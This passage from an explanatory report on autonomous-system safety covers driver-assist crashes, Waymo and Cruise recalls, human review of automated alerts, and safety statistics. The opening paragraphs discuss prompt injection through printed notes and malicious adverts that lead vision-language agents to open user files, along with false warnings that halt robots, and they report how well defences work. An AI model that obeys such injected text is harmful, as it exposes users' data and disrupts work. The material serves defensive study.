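For a car, checking the camera against other evidence is usually more practical. Lidar can show that an object is in the lane even if the camera's classifier can't identify it. Lidar is less useful for signs, because an altered stop sign still has the shape of a stop sign. A map can record where the stop sign should be, though it may be out of date. If either the camera or the other source can make the car stop, an attacker has to fool both to hide something but only one to cause a needless stop.

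Samarakoon and colleagues tested three defences against printed notes. The table shows the percentage of attacks that still succeeded.

| Defence | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Qwen3-VL-32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27.0 | 29.4 | 5.0 |
| Tell the model to ignore writing in the scene | 6.7 | 0.3 | 0.0 |
| Ask the model to check its plan separately | 4.1 | 2.9 | 0.0 |
| Blank out all writing | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

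Blanking out writing works best here because sorting plastic fruit doesn't require reading. It would not suit a robot that sorts medicines, which needs to read the labels. The separate check requires a second call to the model, and some notes fooled the model both times. Warnings in the model's instructions are easy to add but unreliable, and Cao and colleagues found them largely ineffective for agents that read screens.

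Since some commands will get through, designers also need to limit what an agent can do after it has read content from strangers. An agent shopping for glasses needs to open product pages but not the user's bank documents. If the software around the model blocks access to those files, the model can't open them even when it follows instructions in a malicious advertisement. About 72 percent of the cases in VPI-Bench required access to the computer beyond the browser, so an agent confined to a browser couldn't have completed those attacks.

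Such limits make an agent less convenient to use. A user who wants it to fill in a form from a saved document has to grant access for that task, and an agent that can pay only approved shops needs permission to use a new one. The agent can also still do some harm through permitted actions, such as buying the wrong glasses.

A robot needs similar limits on speed, force and reach, enforced by a controller that text in the scene can't change. These limits can prevent an arm from striking someone, but they don't ensure that the robot does its job. *AuthGuard-R* (2026) describes attacks that use false but plausible warnings to keep a robot stopped. In a warehouse, such an attack may delay work by an hour, but a robot carrying urgent medicine needs a way to check whether the warning is real.

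## Handing a decision to a person

A robot that can't tell whether a warning sign is genuine can send a picture of it to someone who can. Designers often settle doubtful cases this way, and customers tend to find a person's involvement reassuring. How much the person helps depends on what they can see, how long they have to decide, and what the machine does while it waits.

A supervising driver watches the road while the car steers, and has to step in without being asked. A remote assistant answers a query from a driverless car. A reviewer of alerts checks what a detector has flagged and decides whether anyone should act on it. The table compares these three roles using the cases in this section.

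| | Supervising driver | Remote assistant | Alert reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the person sees | The road itself | Images from the car, and its question | A video clip or enlarged image |
| Time available | 5 to 12 seconds in two fatal crashes | As long as the car can safely wait | About two minutes in the school case |
| What the system does meanwhile | Keeps driving | Stays stopped | Has already alerted other people |
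| What went wrong | The driver didn't react | The answer was wrong | The right answer didn't stop the police |

### Two drivers who didn't brake

Eight days before the Philadelphia crash, another Ford Mustang Mach-E using BlueCruise hit a Honda CR-V that was stopped in the center lane of Interstate 10 in San Antonio, Texas, and the Honda's driver died. The crash happened at 9:48 p.m. with the Ford going about 75 mph, and neither the Ford nor its driver braked.

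The NTSB investigated the two crashes together. In San Antonio, the road was straight and lit, and the Honda was in the driver's line of sight for about 12 seconds. In Philadelphia, the stopped Elantra was in view for at most about 5 seconds, and the Genesis that swerved around it may have hidden it for part of that time.

Both Fords had a camera on the steering column that tracked the driver's gaze. The system alerted drivers after they looked away from the road for five seconds, but a glance back of just 0.2 seconds reset the timer. A driver could therefore keep looking away for 4.9 seconds and glancing back for 0.2, watching the road 4 percent of the time, and never get an alert.

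The San Antonio driver was following directions to a charging station on the car's screen. He got alerts 29 and 8 seconds before the crash. In the last five seconds he looked at the screen three times, for 1.4, 1.6 and 1 second. His glances at the road in between lasted 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2 seconds. The software classed him as attentive throughout. He later told police that he "saw a black thing, and that's about all."

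The Philadelphia driver received an alert 26 seconds before impact. To find out why the system classed her as attentive after that, investigators put a man in the same model of car and had him hold a phone at the top of the steering wheel. Whenever he looked at the phone, the system recorded that he was looking through the windshield. The camera, mounted on the steering column, couldn't see anything between the wheel and the windshield.

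A stricter timer would have helped in San Antonio, where the driver looked away for 14 to 20 of the last 30 seconds. Euro NCAP, the European car safety rating program, gives its top ratings only to cars that detect a single look away of more than three seconds, or a total of ten seconds within any thirty. The count resets only when the driver looks at the road for two seconds.

In Philadelphia, the car's speed limited how much any alert timer could help. Suppose a driver looks away just as the Elantra comes into view 160 metres ahead, takes two seconds to respond to an alert and then brakes at 8 metres per second squared. At 71 mph, an alert after five seconds comes at the moment of impact. An alert after three seconds comes with about 64 metres left, and the car covers nearly all of that distance before the driver brakes. At the posted 45 mph, the car hits the Elantra at about 23 mph with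 the five-second alert and stops more than 30 metres short of it with the three-second alert.

### Why people stop watching

The NTSB found that both drivers relied too much on the automation, using it without properly monitoring it. Such overreliance is hard to avoid because a driver who has seen the car handle the same highway a hundred times has good reason to expect it to do so again. The rare trip when it fails also looks like every other trip until the last few seconds.

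People are also more likely to miss hazards when hazards are rare. In laboratory research that the NTSB cites, people who expected hazards in half of the driving clips could often spot one in less than half a second. When only 1 percent of the clips contained a hazard, people missed sudden, obvious ones in 57 percent of trials. As a partial automation system improves, the hazards its driver must catch become rarer, which brings the driver closer to the 1 percent condition.

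Some drivers also misjudge what their cars can do. In a survey covering such systems from three manufacturers, 12 to 52 percent of owners, depending on the make, were comfortable treating their car as fully self-driving.

The two BlueCruise crashes show that a driver's presence gives little protection against a known weakness in the car's perception, in this case its trouble with stationary cars at night. They don't show that BlueCruise is more dangerous than ordinary driving, since people without automation also hit stopped cars, and the Philadelphia driver was drunk and speeding.

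The NTSB made six new recommendations in March 2026. It asked NHTSA to require driver monitoring that adds up short glances and can tell whether the driver is looking at the road or at a phone held in front of it. It also wants cars with partial automation to record more data and notify their manufacturers of serious crashes. It asked Ford to improve its monitoring, keep automatic emergency braking on whenever BlueCruise is running, and restrict a cruise control setting that allowed speeds up to 20 mph above the speed limit. Finally, it asked the Department of Transportation for design guidelines.

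The NTSB can't enforce any of this, but the European Union has required distraction warnings in all new vehicles since July 2026. The NTSB considers monitoring only part of the answer and would prefer systems that keep drivers involved. It cites research in which drivers stayed more engaged when they shared the steering with a system that kept the lane less precisely, though this works only if drivers keep their hands on the wheel.

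### A school bus in Austin

A driverless car that is unsure can stop and ask a person, which removes much of the time pressure. On January 12, 2026, a school bus in Austin, Texas, was picking up students with its red lights flashing and both stop arms extended. An empty oncoming Waymo car was the first vehicle to stop for it, according to the preliminary findings in NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026).

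The car sent the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" to a remote assistant in Novi, Michigan, more than 1,000 miles away. The assistant replied "No". The car then drove past the bus while its stop arms were still out, but no crash occurred.

The car was right to hesitate, but the human assistant gave the wrong answer. The simplest explanation is that the assistant misread the scene, but the NTSB hasn't yet determined the cause or said what images the assistant had or how long the answer took. If the assistant was looking at a still image, a strobe that is lit for a tenth of each cycle would look dark nine times out of ten, though the stop arms should still have been visible.

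A car that drives on after a single answer from a remote assistant is treating that answer as a decision, though engineers usually describe it as advice. Suppose the car's perception system gives an 80 percent probability that a school bus's signals are active, and assistants answer correctly 95 percent of the time when asked whether they are. The odds before the answer are 4:1. A "No" is 19 times as likely if the signals are off, so the odds fall to 4:19, which still leaves a 17 percent chance that children are boarding. If passing a loading bus is 20 times as bad as waiting needlessly, the car should wait whenever that chance is above about 5 percent. A second "No", from someone who hadn't seen the first answer and whose errors were independent, would lower it to about 1 percent.

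Five other vehicles passed the same bus, but their drivers made separate mistakes, whereas a weak rule for using an assistant's answer affects every car in Waymo's fleet. The Austin school district has reported several other incidents with Waymo cars. In November 2026, NHTSA began reviewing whether the company's December 2025 recall had fixed the problem, because most of the incidents happened after Waymo said it had finished updating the cars (Reuters' *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026)). Better detection of buses can't fully fix the problem if one wrong answer from an assistant can still send a car forward.

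### A cancelled alarm at Kenwood High School

The reviewers in Baltimore County gave the right answer. On the evening of October 20, 2025, 16-year-old Taki Allen was eating chips with friends outside Kenwood High School after football practice when Omnilert's gun detection software flagged him. Baltimore County Public Schools (2025) published this timeline:

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 7:04 p.m. | Omnilert issues the alert |
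| 7:05–7:06 | Two school safety officials and a police representative review it and cancel it |
| 7:17 | The principal reports the alert to the school's police officer, who calls the local precinct |
| 7:23 | The first officer arrives, looking for a suspicious person with a weapon |

Under the district's rules, a canceled alert requires no further action, and everyone else receives alerts only for information. Maryland's inspector general for education found out why this didn't work. According to The Baltimore Banner, 15 people received the alert, ten of them in the police department. The cancellation arrived as a separate text message, which was easy to miss while zooming in on the image on a phone. The principal had zoomed in, and noticed the cancellation only after police had cleared the school grounds.

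The inspector general also found that the student's hand movement, including the hand's position and angle, had triggered the alert, not just the bag of chips. The district said it had trained administrators in person before switching the system on, but had no attendance records to prove it. The inspector general recommended reconsidering how many people receive alerts, having staff view them in the Omnilert app, and holding training twice a year.

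Until then, people had filtered the software's output quite effectively. Matthews (2026) reports in *What is Omnilalert?* that Omnilert's monitoring service screened out 96 percent of the objects the software flagged, and that fewer than 1 percent of the alerts the service passed on to the district required police. So fewer than one in 2,500 flagged objects required police, as one would expect when guns are so rare.

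In November 2026, Allen and three friends sued Omnilert, the county, school officials and police officers. No court has yet tested their allegations. They allege that at least six police cars and eight officers arrived, and that the officers, several with guns drawn, forced all four boys to their knees, handcuffed them and searched them (Simpson, 2026, *School's AI Surveillance System Flagged Student's Bag of Doritos as a Gun*). They also allege that the software gave a 90 percent probability of a gun, and that the principal sent the school's police officer a screenshot of the alert.

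If 90 percent is a typical score for an alert, the scores are badly calibrated. The students also claim that over 99 percent of alerts were false. That goes beyond the inspector general's findings, because some of the alerts that didn't need police showed replica weapons or other objects worth checking. Omnilert says its system worked as designed because it found a possible threat and sent it to people for review.

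Allen's grandfather believes racial bias played a part, and he asks whether the principal would have called the police about white students. The inspector general found no bias in the software's alert, but that finding doesn't cover the principal's decision.

People who review alerts also can't correct a miss, because a miss produces no alert. A student wounded in a January 2025 shooting at Antioch High School in Nashville is suing Omnilert, alleging that its software failed to detect the gunman's pistol.

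### When experts follow wrong suggestions

Unlike these three cases, experiments with radiologists show how often people accept a machine's mistakes, because researchers can plant the mistakes. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to grade 50 mammograms on the standard scale of suspicion. Each mammogram came with a suggested grade, supposedly from AI. The first ten suggestions were right, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The table shows the percentage of mammograms that the radiologists graded correctly.

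| Radiologists | Suggestion right | Suggestion wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7 | 19.8 |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3 | 24.8 |
| Very experienced | 82.3 | 45.5 |

Experience helped, but even the most experienced group of radiologists got more than half of the grades wrong when the suggestion was wrong. All the radiologists saw a suggestion for every image, so these results don't show how well they would have done without suggestions.

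In *Can incorrect artificial intelligence (AI) results impact radiologists, and if so, what can we do about it?*, Bernstein, Atalay and colleagues (2023) had six radiologists judge 90 chest X-rays, first without suggestions and then with suggestions from a supposed AI. When it wrongly gave the all-clear, their miss rate rose from 2.7 to 33.0 percent. When it wrongly reported something suspicious, their false alarm rate rose from 51.4 to 86.0 percent. If the software also drew a box around the suspicious area in the images it flagged, the miss rate after a wrong all-clear was 20.7 percent. Only four images had a wrong all-clear, so the exact figures are uncertain, but the radiologists had mostly judged those four correctly without help.

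A person who checks a system's answers can also spoil correct ones. Let w be the share of the system's answers that are wrong, c the share of those that the person corrects, and s the share of right answers that the person changes to wrong ones. The check improves accuracy only if

w × c > (1 − w) × s

The very experienced mammogram readers corrected 45.5 percent of the software's wrong grades but gave a wrong grade in 17.7 percent of the cases it got right. At those rates, they would improve on the software only if it was wrong more than 28 percent of the time. This test is too harsh for a clinic because it counts a slightly wrong grade as heavily as a missed cancer. Still, a hospital that adds a human check without measuring both rates doesn't know whether the check helps.

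### What makes a human check work

The person needs evidence independent of the system's answer. A radiologist can record an opinion before seeing the software's, and a remote assistant can get a few seconds of video from several cameras with the neutral question "What is the bus doing?" This takes longer than approving a suggestion, so it makes most sense where a mistake would be serious.

The machine should also give the person the time they need. A driverless car can often do this by stopping, as the Waymo car did. A car with a supervising driver can slow down when the driver looks away, before it detects any hazard. Giving people more time has drawbacks, because a stopped car blocks traffic and a delayed gun alert could lead to deaths.

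The person's decision also has to control the action. In Baltimore County, the software could have held the other notifications for about two minutes, until the reviewers had decided. If that delay is too long in a real shooting, a cancellation could replace the image on every phone, and police could check the alert's status before sending armed officers. When a car has stopped for a possible school bus, any assistant should be able to keep it waiting, but should need stronger evidence to send it past.

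Finally, someone has to measure how well the people do in their normal working conditions. A company can mix recorded scenes with known answers into its assistants' usual work. If their errors are independent, the company needs 59 correct answers in a row to show with 95 percent confidence that the error rate is below 5 percent, and 299 to show that it is below 1 percent. The scenes should be about as rare as they are in real life, because people who expect a test every few minutes will be more alert than usual.

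Measurement also depends on hearing about failures. Ford learned of the San Antonio crash two weeks later, when the driver posted about it in an online forum, and of the Philadelphia crash a month later, when the NTSB called.

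## Finding which step failed after an incident

Once a company learns of a failure, it has to work out which part of the system caused it. If a car hit a hazard, for example, engineers need to know whether the car had detected it before they can decide whether to retrain the detector or improve the planner.

### Four questions and the logs they need

An investigator can follow the data from the sensors to the brakes, asking four questions in order:

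1. Did a sensor record the thing that mattered? This needs the raw camera, radar and lidar data, and any warnings about glare, dirt or faults.
2. Did the output report it? This needs every detection with its class, position and confidence score, including those that fell below the threshold.
3. Did the system track it and predict its movement correctly? This needs each object's history and all the predicted paths with their probabilities.
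4. Was the response right, given all that? This needs the planned path, the alternatives the planner rejected, the commands to the brakes and steering, and any messages to and from a remote assistant.

The first "no" marks the earliest fault, but there may be others. To find them, engineers can correct the faulty output in the recording and rerun the later steps. In Philadelphia, the camera recorded the stopped Elantra, but the output was "No vehicle". If engineers replaced that entry with a stationary car at the highest confidence level, the emergency braking could act, but the cruise control would still ignore the car at that speed. The Tempe crash also involved more than one fault, since a deliberate pause in braking followed the wrong predictions.

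Investigators need logs with a common clock and frequent entries. The Ford in Philadelphia covered 6.4 metres between consecutive log entries. Investigators also need the exact versions of the software and the map, because a later version may behave differently on the same recording.

Cars can't store everything their cameras capture. A 12-megapixel camera that takes ten pictures a second produces about 4.3 terabytes in a ten-hour day, at one byte per pixel. Companies therefore usually save raw data only around certain events. If only a collision triggers saving, a car that narrowly misses someone may leave investigators no pictures to examine.

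NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), a letter to Waymo about its cars' behavior around school buses, shows what a regulator can ask for. The agency requested video from at least 30 seconds before each incident, including video of any remote assistance, beside a synchronized display of the car's planned paths, its predicted paths for other road users, and the speeds of the car and other road users. If this didn't explain the car's behavior, Waymo was to add views of perception and planning.

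An end-to-end system may have no predicted paths or object list to display. Engineers can instead edit the recording, for example by erasing the school bus from the images, and check whether the steering and braking commands change. If the commands change, the network registered the bus in some form and the fault is more likely in how it responded; otherwise, it wasn't responding to the bus. This test can't distinguish a wrong prediction from a wrong decision, and the commands may change because of flaws in the edited images rather than the missing bus.

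### School buses: a prediction that changed a decision

US manufacturers must file a report with NHTSA when they decide a vehicle has a safety defect. Waymo owns all its cars, so its recalls are usually software updates or new limits on where the cars drive.

NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) covers 3,067 Waymo vehicles. In it, Waymo describes cars that slowed or stopped for a school bus and then moved on while the bus's lights were still flashing or its stop arm was still out. The cars already had a feature for getting out of the way of priority vehicles, such as buses. In mid-September 2025, most of the fleet received software with a new method for predicting what other road users intended to do. With this method, the software sometimes classified a car waiting for a school bus as blocking the bus or another priority vehicle, so the car drove on.

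The cars had detected the buses, so the earliest fault was in prediction. But the decision was also wrong, because a car should wait for a school bus that is loading children even if it is in the bus's way. Waymo changed the decision step to give waiting priority over clearing the way. This is a better fix than restoring the old prediction method, since it also protects against future prediction errors.

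Waymo noticed the problem fairly quickly. Its monitoring recorded the first known case on September 22, and engineers found the cause in October while investigating a rise in such cases. The update reached every affected car between November 5 and 17. Waymo linked the behavior to 12 citations and no collisions.

Waymo's cars kept passing school buses after the update. Schools in Austin recorded 19 violations in total, and schools in Atlanta recorded six (St-Pierre, 2026, *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo*). Waymo says it hasn't received a school-bus citation since March 2026.

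The update may have worked as Waymo designed it, even though violations continued. In the January case in Austin, a remote assistant wrongly told the car that the bus's signals were off, and a change to the planner's priorities couldn't have corrected that answer. Reuters reports that NHTSA's new review will investigate the causes of the later incidents and judge the remedy. If several faults can make a car pass a bus, fixing one of them may reduce violations without ending them.

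### Flooding: a hazard detected and entered

On April 20, 2026, an empty Waymo car came to a flooded section of a road with a 40 mph limit. It detected water that it might not be able to cross, slowed down and kept going, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026). Waymo recalled 3,791 vehicles because their software could do the same on other higher-speed roads.

The filing suggests that the failure was in the decision step. The earlier specification for flooded roads requires the car to stop before the edge of standing water of unknown depth, and Waymo's description of the water as "potentially untraversable" seems to fit that row. Late detection is also possible, because Waymo doesn't say how far away the car was when it detected the water. With the delay and wet-road braking assumed in that specification, a car at 40 mph needs 49 metres to stop. If it detected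 the water only 30 metres away, it would enter at more than 27 mph even with full braking. But Waymo describes the defect as slowing without stopping, which suggests that the car could have stopped but didn't.

Waymo's first remedy did not change that decision. On the day of the incident, the company used weather-related controls and map changes to keep its cars away from fast roads that were likely to flood. This restriction could take effect at once, while a change to the software needed more work. As of its May filing, Waymo was still developing the final remedy.

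### Closed freeway lanes: four rounds of incidents

Waymo's trouble with freeway closures began before the June recall and continued after it. The table combines the incidents in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) with those from the November recall, which Rivers (2026) reports in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*.

| Dates in 2026 | Entries into closed lanes or work zones | What followed |
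|---|---|---|
| April 11 and 19 | 6, in Phoenix | Freeway restrictions, then measures to improve the response to closures |
| May 18 | 7, in the San Francisco Bay Area | Freeway restrictions, then the June recall |
| October 1 to November 6 | 8 | A software update on November 6 |
| November 9 | 3 | California's ban and a nationwide pause |

In Phoenix, the cars didn't recognise ramp-closure signs and drove past them into planned construction zones. Waymo doesn't say whether the cameras had a clear view of the signs. In the Bay Area, cars drove between the cones that marked a closed lane. Waymo says the system gave too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards "and/or" failed to recognise the construction zone. A car with the first fault might identify the cones correctly and still enter the closed lane to avoid a merging truck, while a car with the second wouldn't detect that the lane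 was closed.

Elliot Slade, a passenger in one of the Bay Area cars, said the car "started freaking out" as the lanes merged, then accelerated to 70 mph in the construction lane. He also said nobody answered when he and his fiancée called for help (The Washington Times, 2026). His account is consistent with a conflict between hazards, but a passenger can't see what the software detected.

The June remedy covered both possible faults. It improved recognition of construction zones, gave them higher priority and made cars slow down when they might be in one. Waymo also improved its handling of planned closures and gave remote assistants more ways to help a car that had entered one. It resumed freeway rides on June 25 and finished updating all 3,871 affected vehicles four days later.

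By November, Waymo was recalling 4,488 vehicles for "improperly recognizing and failing to avoid" closed lanes, according to a filing quoted in *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (Wilkins, 2026). Waymo took all its cars off freeways while the final remedy was still in development.

#### Why the June remedy didn't hold

The most likely explanation is that the update worked better on the closures Waymo had studied than on others. Closures differ in their signs, the spacing of their cones and the way the remaining lanes bend around them. Slowing down in a possible construction zone helps only if the car detects that it may be in one, and a list of planned closures helps only if the list is complete and the crew starts on time. If the fleet encounters 200 closed lanes in a month and handles 98 percent of them correctly, it will still enter four.

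Something may also have changed in the autumn. The reported list of later entries starts on October 1, 98 days after freeway rides resumed. At the later rate of eight entries in 37 days, there would have been about 21 in that time. Either the remedy worked for a while or the list leaves out earlier cases. A new software release could have weakened the remedy, as one did with the school buses, and so could more freeway driving. The November recall also covers the sixth-generation system, whereas the June recall covered only the fifth. Public accounts don't give enough detail to choose between these explanations.

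The November 6 update is harder to excuse, because the filing describes three more entries three days later. The dates are slightly uncertain. Associated Press' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026) reports that three cars entered a closure on Highway 101 on November 5, which would be before the update. KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’*, published on November 17, puts that incident in the previous week, which fits November 9.

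California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo from the state's freeways starting November 11. According to KQED, the department noted that the new incidents happened after Waymo took corrective action following May 18, and said the ban would last until the company showed it had fixed the problem. Waymo told Newsweek that the Highway 101 incidents caused no collisions or injuries (Paoletto, 2026, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*). The ban is still reasonable, because the same error that does no harm in an empty closed lane could kill a road worker on another night.

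### Police who change the rules

The ban also followed an incident on Highway 280 in San Francisco, where the California Highway Patrol was running a traffic break. Hogan explains in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis* that patrol cars in a traffic break weave slowly across all the lanes with their lights on, so that nobody can pass. A Waymo car tried to pass and drove briefly onto the shoulder before police blocked it.

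If the software treated the patrol cars as ordinary slow vehicles, the fault was in understanding the scene, but if it recognised them as police holding back traffic, the fault was in the decision. A detector can correctly label each car "police vehicle" and still miss that the cars' movement is an instruction to other drivers.

Waymo's other November recall concerns officers who direct traffic by hand. In the collision that led to it, a car followed an officer's directions until something briefly blocked its view of the officer (Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026)). Rivers describes the defect as a failure to stay stopped for police hand signals. The car may therefore have discarded the instruction when it could no longer detect the officer, much as a tracker can delete the track of a pedestrian hidden behind a van.

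Waymo finished the software update for this on November 6, before it filed the recall.

### Cruise: a collision misread

On the night of October 2, 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a woman crossing the street and threw her into the path of a driverless car run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The Cruise car braked but hit her too. It stopped, then tried to pull over with her underneath, dragging her about 20 feet at up to 7.7 mph. She survived with severe injuries.

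Cruise hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to investigate, and the engineering firm Exponent did the technical analysis. Exponent reported in January 2024 that the car had classified the impact as a collision with its side, although it had hit the woman with its front. The software responded to side collisions by leaving the traffic lane, which can be sensible after a scrape with another car but is disastrous when someone is under the vehicle.

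A camera on the left side recorded her feet and lower legs throughout. The software detected her legs briefly but didn't classify or track them, so the answer to the procedure's first question is yes and to the second is no. The decision followed from the misreading, but a more cautious rule could still have prevented the dragging. The car had detected a pedestrian nearby, then registered a collision and could no longer locate her, which should have been enough to keep it still until someone had checked.

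Cruise recalled 950 vehicles in November 2023 and changed the software so that cars would remain stationary after a similar crash.

### Where the faults were

In the table, "seen" means a sensor recorded the relevant thing, and "understood" means the output described it correctly. "Predicted" includes tracking. The first row comes from NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* (2025), which covers 16 collisions with chains, gates and similar barriers.

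| Case | Seen | Understood | Predicted | Decided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo, chains and gates | Unknown | Possible fault | Not relevant | Possible fault |
| Waymo, school buses, autumn 2025 | Yes | Yes | Fault | Fault |
| Waymo, flooded road | Yes | Water yes, depth unknown | Not relevant | Probable fault |
| Waymo, ramp signs in Phoenix | Unknown | Fault | Not relevant | Unknown |
| Waymo, Bay Area cones in May | Unknown | Possible fault | Unknown | Possible fault |
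| Waymo, closed lanes in autumn 2026 | Unknown | Fault | Unknown | Fault |
| Waymo, officer directing traffic | View blocked | Yes, at first | Possible fault | Possible fault |
| Cruise, San Francisco | Yes | Fault | Fault | Followed from the misreading |

Many cells are uncertain because the companies wrote most of the descriptions themselves. In the filing on chains and gates, Waymo attributes the collisions to how the system detected the barrier "or" how it responded, which leaves open whether the detector or the planner was at fault. Waymo's engineers presumably know more. The form has a separate space for the cause of the defect. Waymo gave no answer there in any of the four filings from May 2025 to June 2026, though the school-bus filing explains the cause elsewhere.

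Companies have a reason to word their filings carefully, since a filing can become evidence in a lawsuit. Cruise went further by omitting from its first report to NHTSA that its car had dragged the woman. NHTSA later fined the company $1.5 million for incomplete reporting, and Cruise admitted in a settlement with federal prosecutors that it had submitted a false report. Without the video, investigators would have had a report of a car that hit a pedestrian and stopped.

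Incidents without a crash are even harder to count. A standing NHTSA order requires companies to report certain crashes, but a car can illegally pass a school bus without causing a reportable one. The agency opened its school-bus investigation because of media reports, almost four weeks after Waymo's monitoring recorded the first known case (NHTSA, *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus*, 2025). Many school buses have cameras that film passing cars, so these violations are easier to find than most. If a car recognises a closed lane at the last moment and swerves back, nobody outside the company might notice.

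The number of recalls is a poor way to compare companies. A company that monitors its cars closely will find more defects than one that waits for complaints, and a large fleet will encounter more unusual situations than a small one.

### A strike on a school in Minab

In the war on Iran that the United States and Israel began on February 28, 2026, one strike killed about 120 children at a school in Minab. Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026) describes the role of Maven, an AI-enabled military system from Palantir that helped US forces hit more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. Press reports citing US officials blame outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI. The Pentagon hadn't released its own findings by November 26.

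Those explanations place the fault at different steps, and all of them could be true. If the intelligence was old, software or an analyst could have described a picture of the site correctly and still been wrong about what was there on the day of the strike. The first question would then also need to cover when the sensor recorded the scene. If someone warned that the building was a school and the strike went ahead, the decision was wrong, whatever the software had reported.

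Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India. Maven reportedly used Anthropic's model Claude at the time. The Next Web reported in June that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said a human makes the final decision in such strikes, and that he didn't know what part Claude had played in this one, if any. A human decision doesn't rule out a software fault, because the person may have relied on a wrong description. Forces hit 1,000 targets in 24 hours, an average of one every 86 seconds. Many people may have reviewed targets at the same time, so that average doesn't show how long anyone spent reviewing the school.

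The public record doesn't establish whether a vision model examined the site. To find which step failed, investigators would need the dates of the images, the history of the site's entry in the target database, the software's recommendation and any warnings. They would also need to know what the person who approved the strike saw and how long they looked at it.

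## Showing that a system is safe enough to act

Waymo cars drove into closed lanes and a Cruise car dragged a pedestrian, even though both companies had tested their software. A company therefore has to know what its tests can prove before releasing a driverless car. A high score on labelled images, the usual measure of a vision system, proves little about safety.

### What a benchmark score leaves out

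An average score can hide poor performance on a rare group. Suppose a test contains 20,000 pedestrians, 50 of whom use wheelchairs. A detector that finds 99 percent of the others but only 40 percent of the wheelchair users still finds 98.9 percent of pedestrians overall. Scoring each group separately would reveal the problem, but as the groups get narrower, they soon contain too few examples for a reliable score. The same test might contain only two wheelchair users in the rain at night.

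The labels can also be wrong. *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller, 2021) estimated that at least 6 percent of the labels in ImageNet's validation set were errors. In a driving test, annotators might overlook a child half hidden by a van. The test would then not penalize a detector for missing the child, and would count a correct detection as a false alarm.

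Ordinary scores also count a missed parked car on a side street as heavily as a missed pedestrian straight ahead. Philion, Kar and Fidler (2020), in *Learning to Evaluate Perception Models Using Planner-Centric Metrics*, proposed running a planner twice on each scene, once with the labelled objects and once with the detector's output. The planner assigns a probability to each place the car might go next, and the score is the difference between the two sets of probabilities:

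D = Σ p × log₂(p/q)

Here p is the probability the planner assigns to a place when it has the true objects, and q is the probability it assigns when it has the detected ones. Suppose the true objects include a pedestrian ahead and a parked car, and the planner assigns 90 percent to stopping and 10 percent to driving on. If the detector misses the pedestrian and the two percentages swap, D is 2.5 bits. If it misses the parked car instead and the percentages change to 89 and 11, D is less than 0.001 bits.

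This measure depends on the planner. If the planner ignores pedestrians, every missed pedestrian looks harmless. In *On Offline Evaluation of 3D Object Detection for Autonomous Driving*, Schreier, Renz and colleagues (2023) ran 16 detectors in a complete driving system in a simulator to test how well detector scores predict driving performance. A score that combined average precision with errors in position, size, direction and speed was a better predictor than average precision alone. They also warned against relying only on planner-based measures.

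End-to-end systems have a similar problem. In *On Offline Evaluation of Vision-based Driving Models*, Codevilla, López and colleagues (2018) found that two networks with the same average error on recorded drives could differ greatly in how well they drove.

### How many miles without a death

If a system fails with probability p in each trial, the chance of n trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting that chance to 5 percent gives the 95 percent upper limit on p, which is about 3/n because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. A detector that finds all 50 wheelchair users in a test could still miss 6 percent of wheelchair users in general.

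Kalra and Paddock (2016) applied this to road deaths in *Driving to Safety*. They used a US rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles driven, so a driverless fleet would need to drive 275 million miles without a death to show that its death rate is no higher. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 mph would take 12.5 years to cover that distance. A single death would raise the requirement to about 435 million miles. Measuring the fleet's death rate to within 20 percent would take about 8.8 billion miles.

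The required mileage also changes with the benchmark rate. According to *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026), the US rate has varied between about 1.1 and 1.4 since 2014, and at 1.4 the requirement falls to 214 million miles. City streets have a different rate from the country as a whole. The calculation also assumes that every mile is equally risky and that the software stays the same throughout, neither of which is true of a real fleet.

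### Simulation, staged tests and near misses

Developers can't wait for enough deaths to measure the rate directly, so they estimate it by adding up the risk from each scenario. If another car cuts in dangerously once every 10,000 miles, and the software crashes in one of every 10,000 simulated cut-ins, cut-ins would cause one crash per 100 million miles. The estimate is reliable only if the list of scenarios is complete, the frequencies are accurate and the simulator is realistic. A simulator that gives the planner a perfect list of objects, as in Volvo's reconstruction of the Tempe crash, doesn't test perception.

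Waymo reconstructed fatal crashes between human drivers in Chandler, Arizona, and replaced one driver in each crash with its own software. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who started the conflict, and 82 percent when it replaced the other driver. This is good evidence about the mistakes people make, but it can't cover mistakes that only a driverless car makes, such as passing a school bus because a remote assistant gave the wrong answer.

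Tests on a closed track use real sensors, real brakes and a child-sized dummy. Engineers can repeat them in rain and at night, but they run hundreds of trials instead of millions, and the dummy moves only in ways they planned.

Near misses are much more common than crashes, so a team that counts them can detect a change in safety sooner. To estimate the number of crashes from near misses, the team has to assume a stable ratio, say one injury crash per 1,000 near misses. A software update can change that ratio. If the team uses hard braking to count near misses, and the new version brakes later and less often, the count will fall while the danger grows.

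### Waymo's 271 million miles

The largest body of direct evidence comes from Waymo, whose cars drove 271.3 million miles without a human driver through June 2026 in five metropolitan areas. The company reports about 183 injury crashes over that distance, or 0.67 per million miles, which is 82 percent lower than the rate of 3.77 for human drivers.

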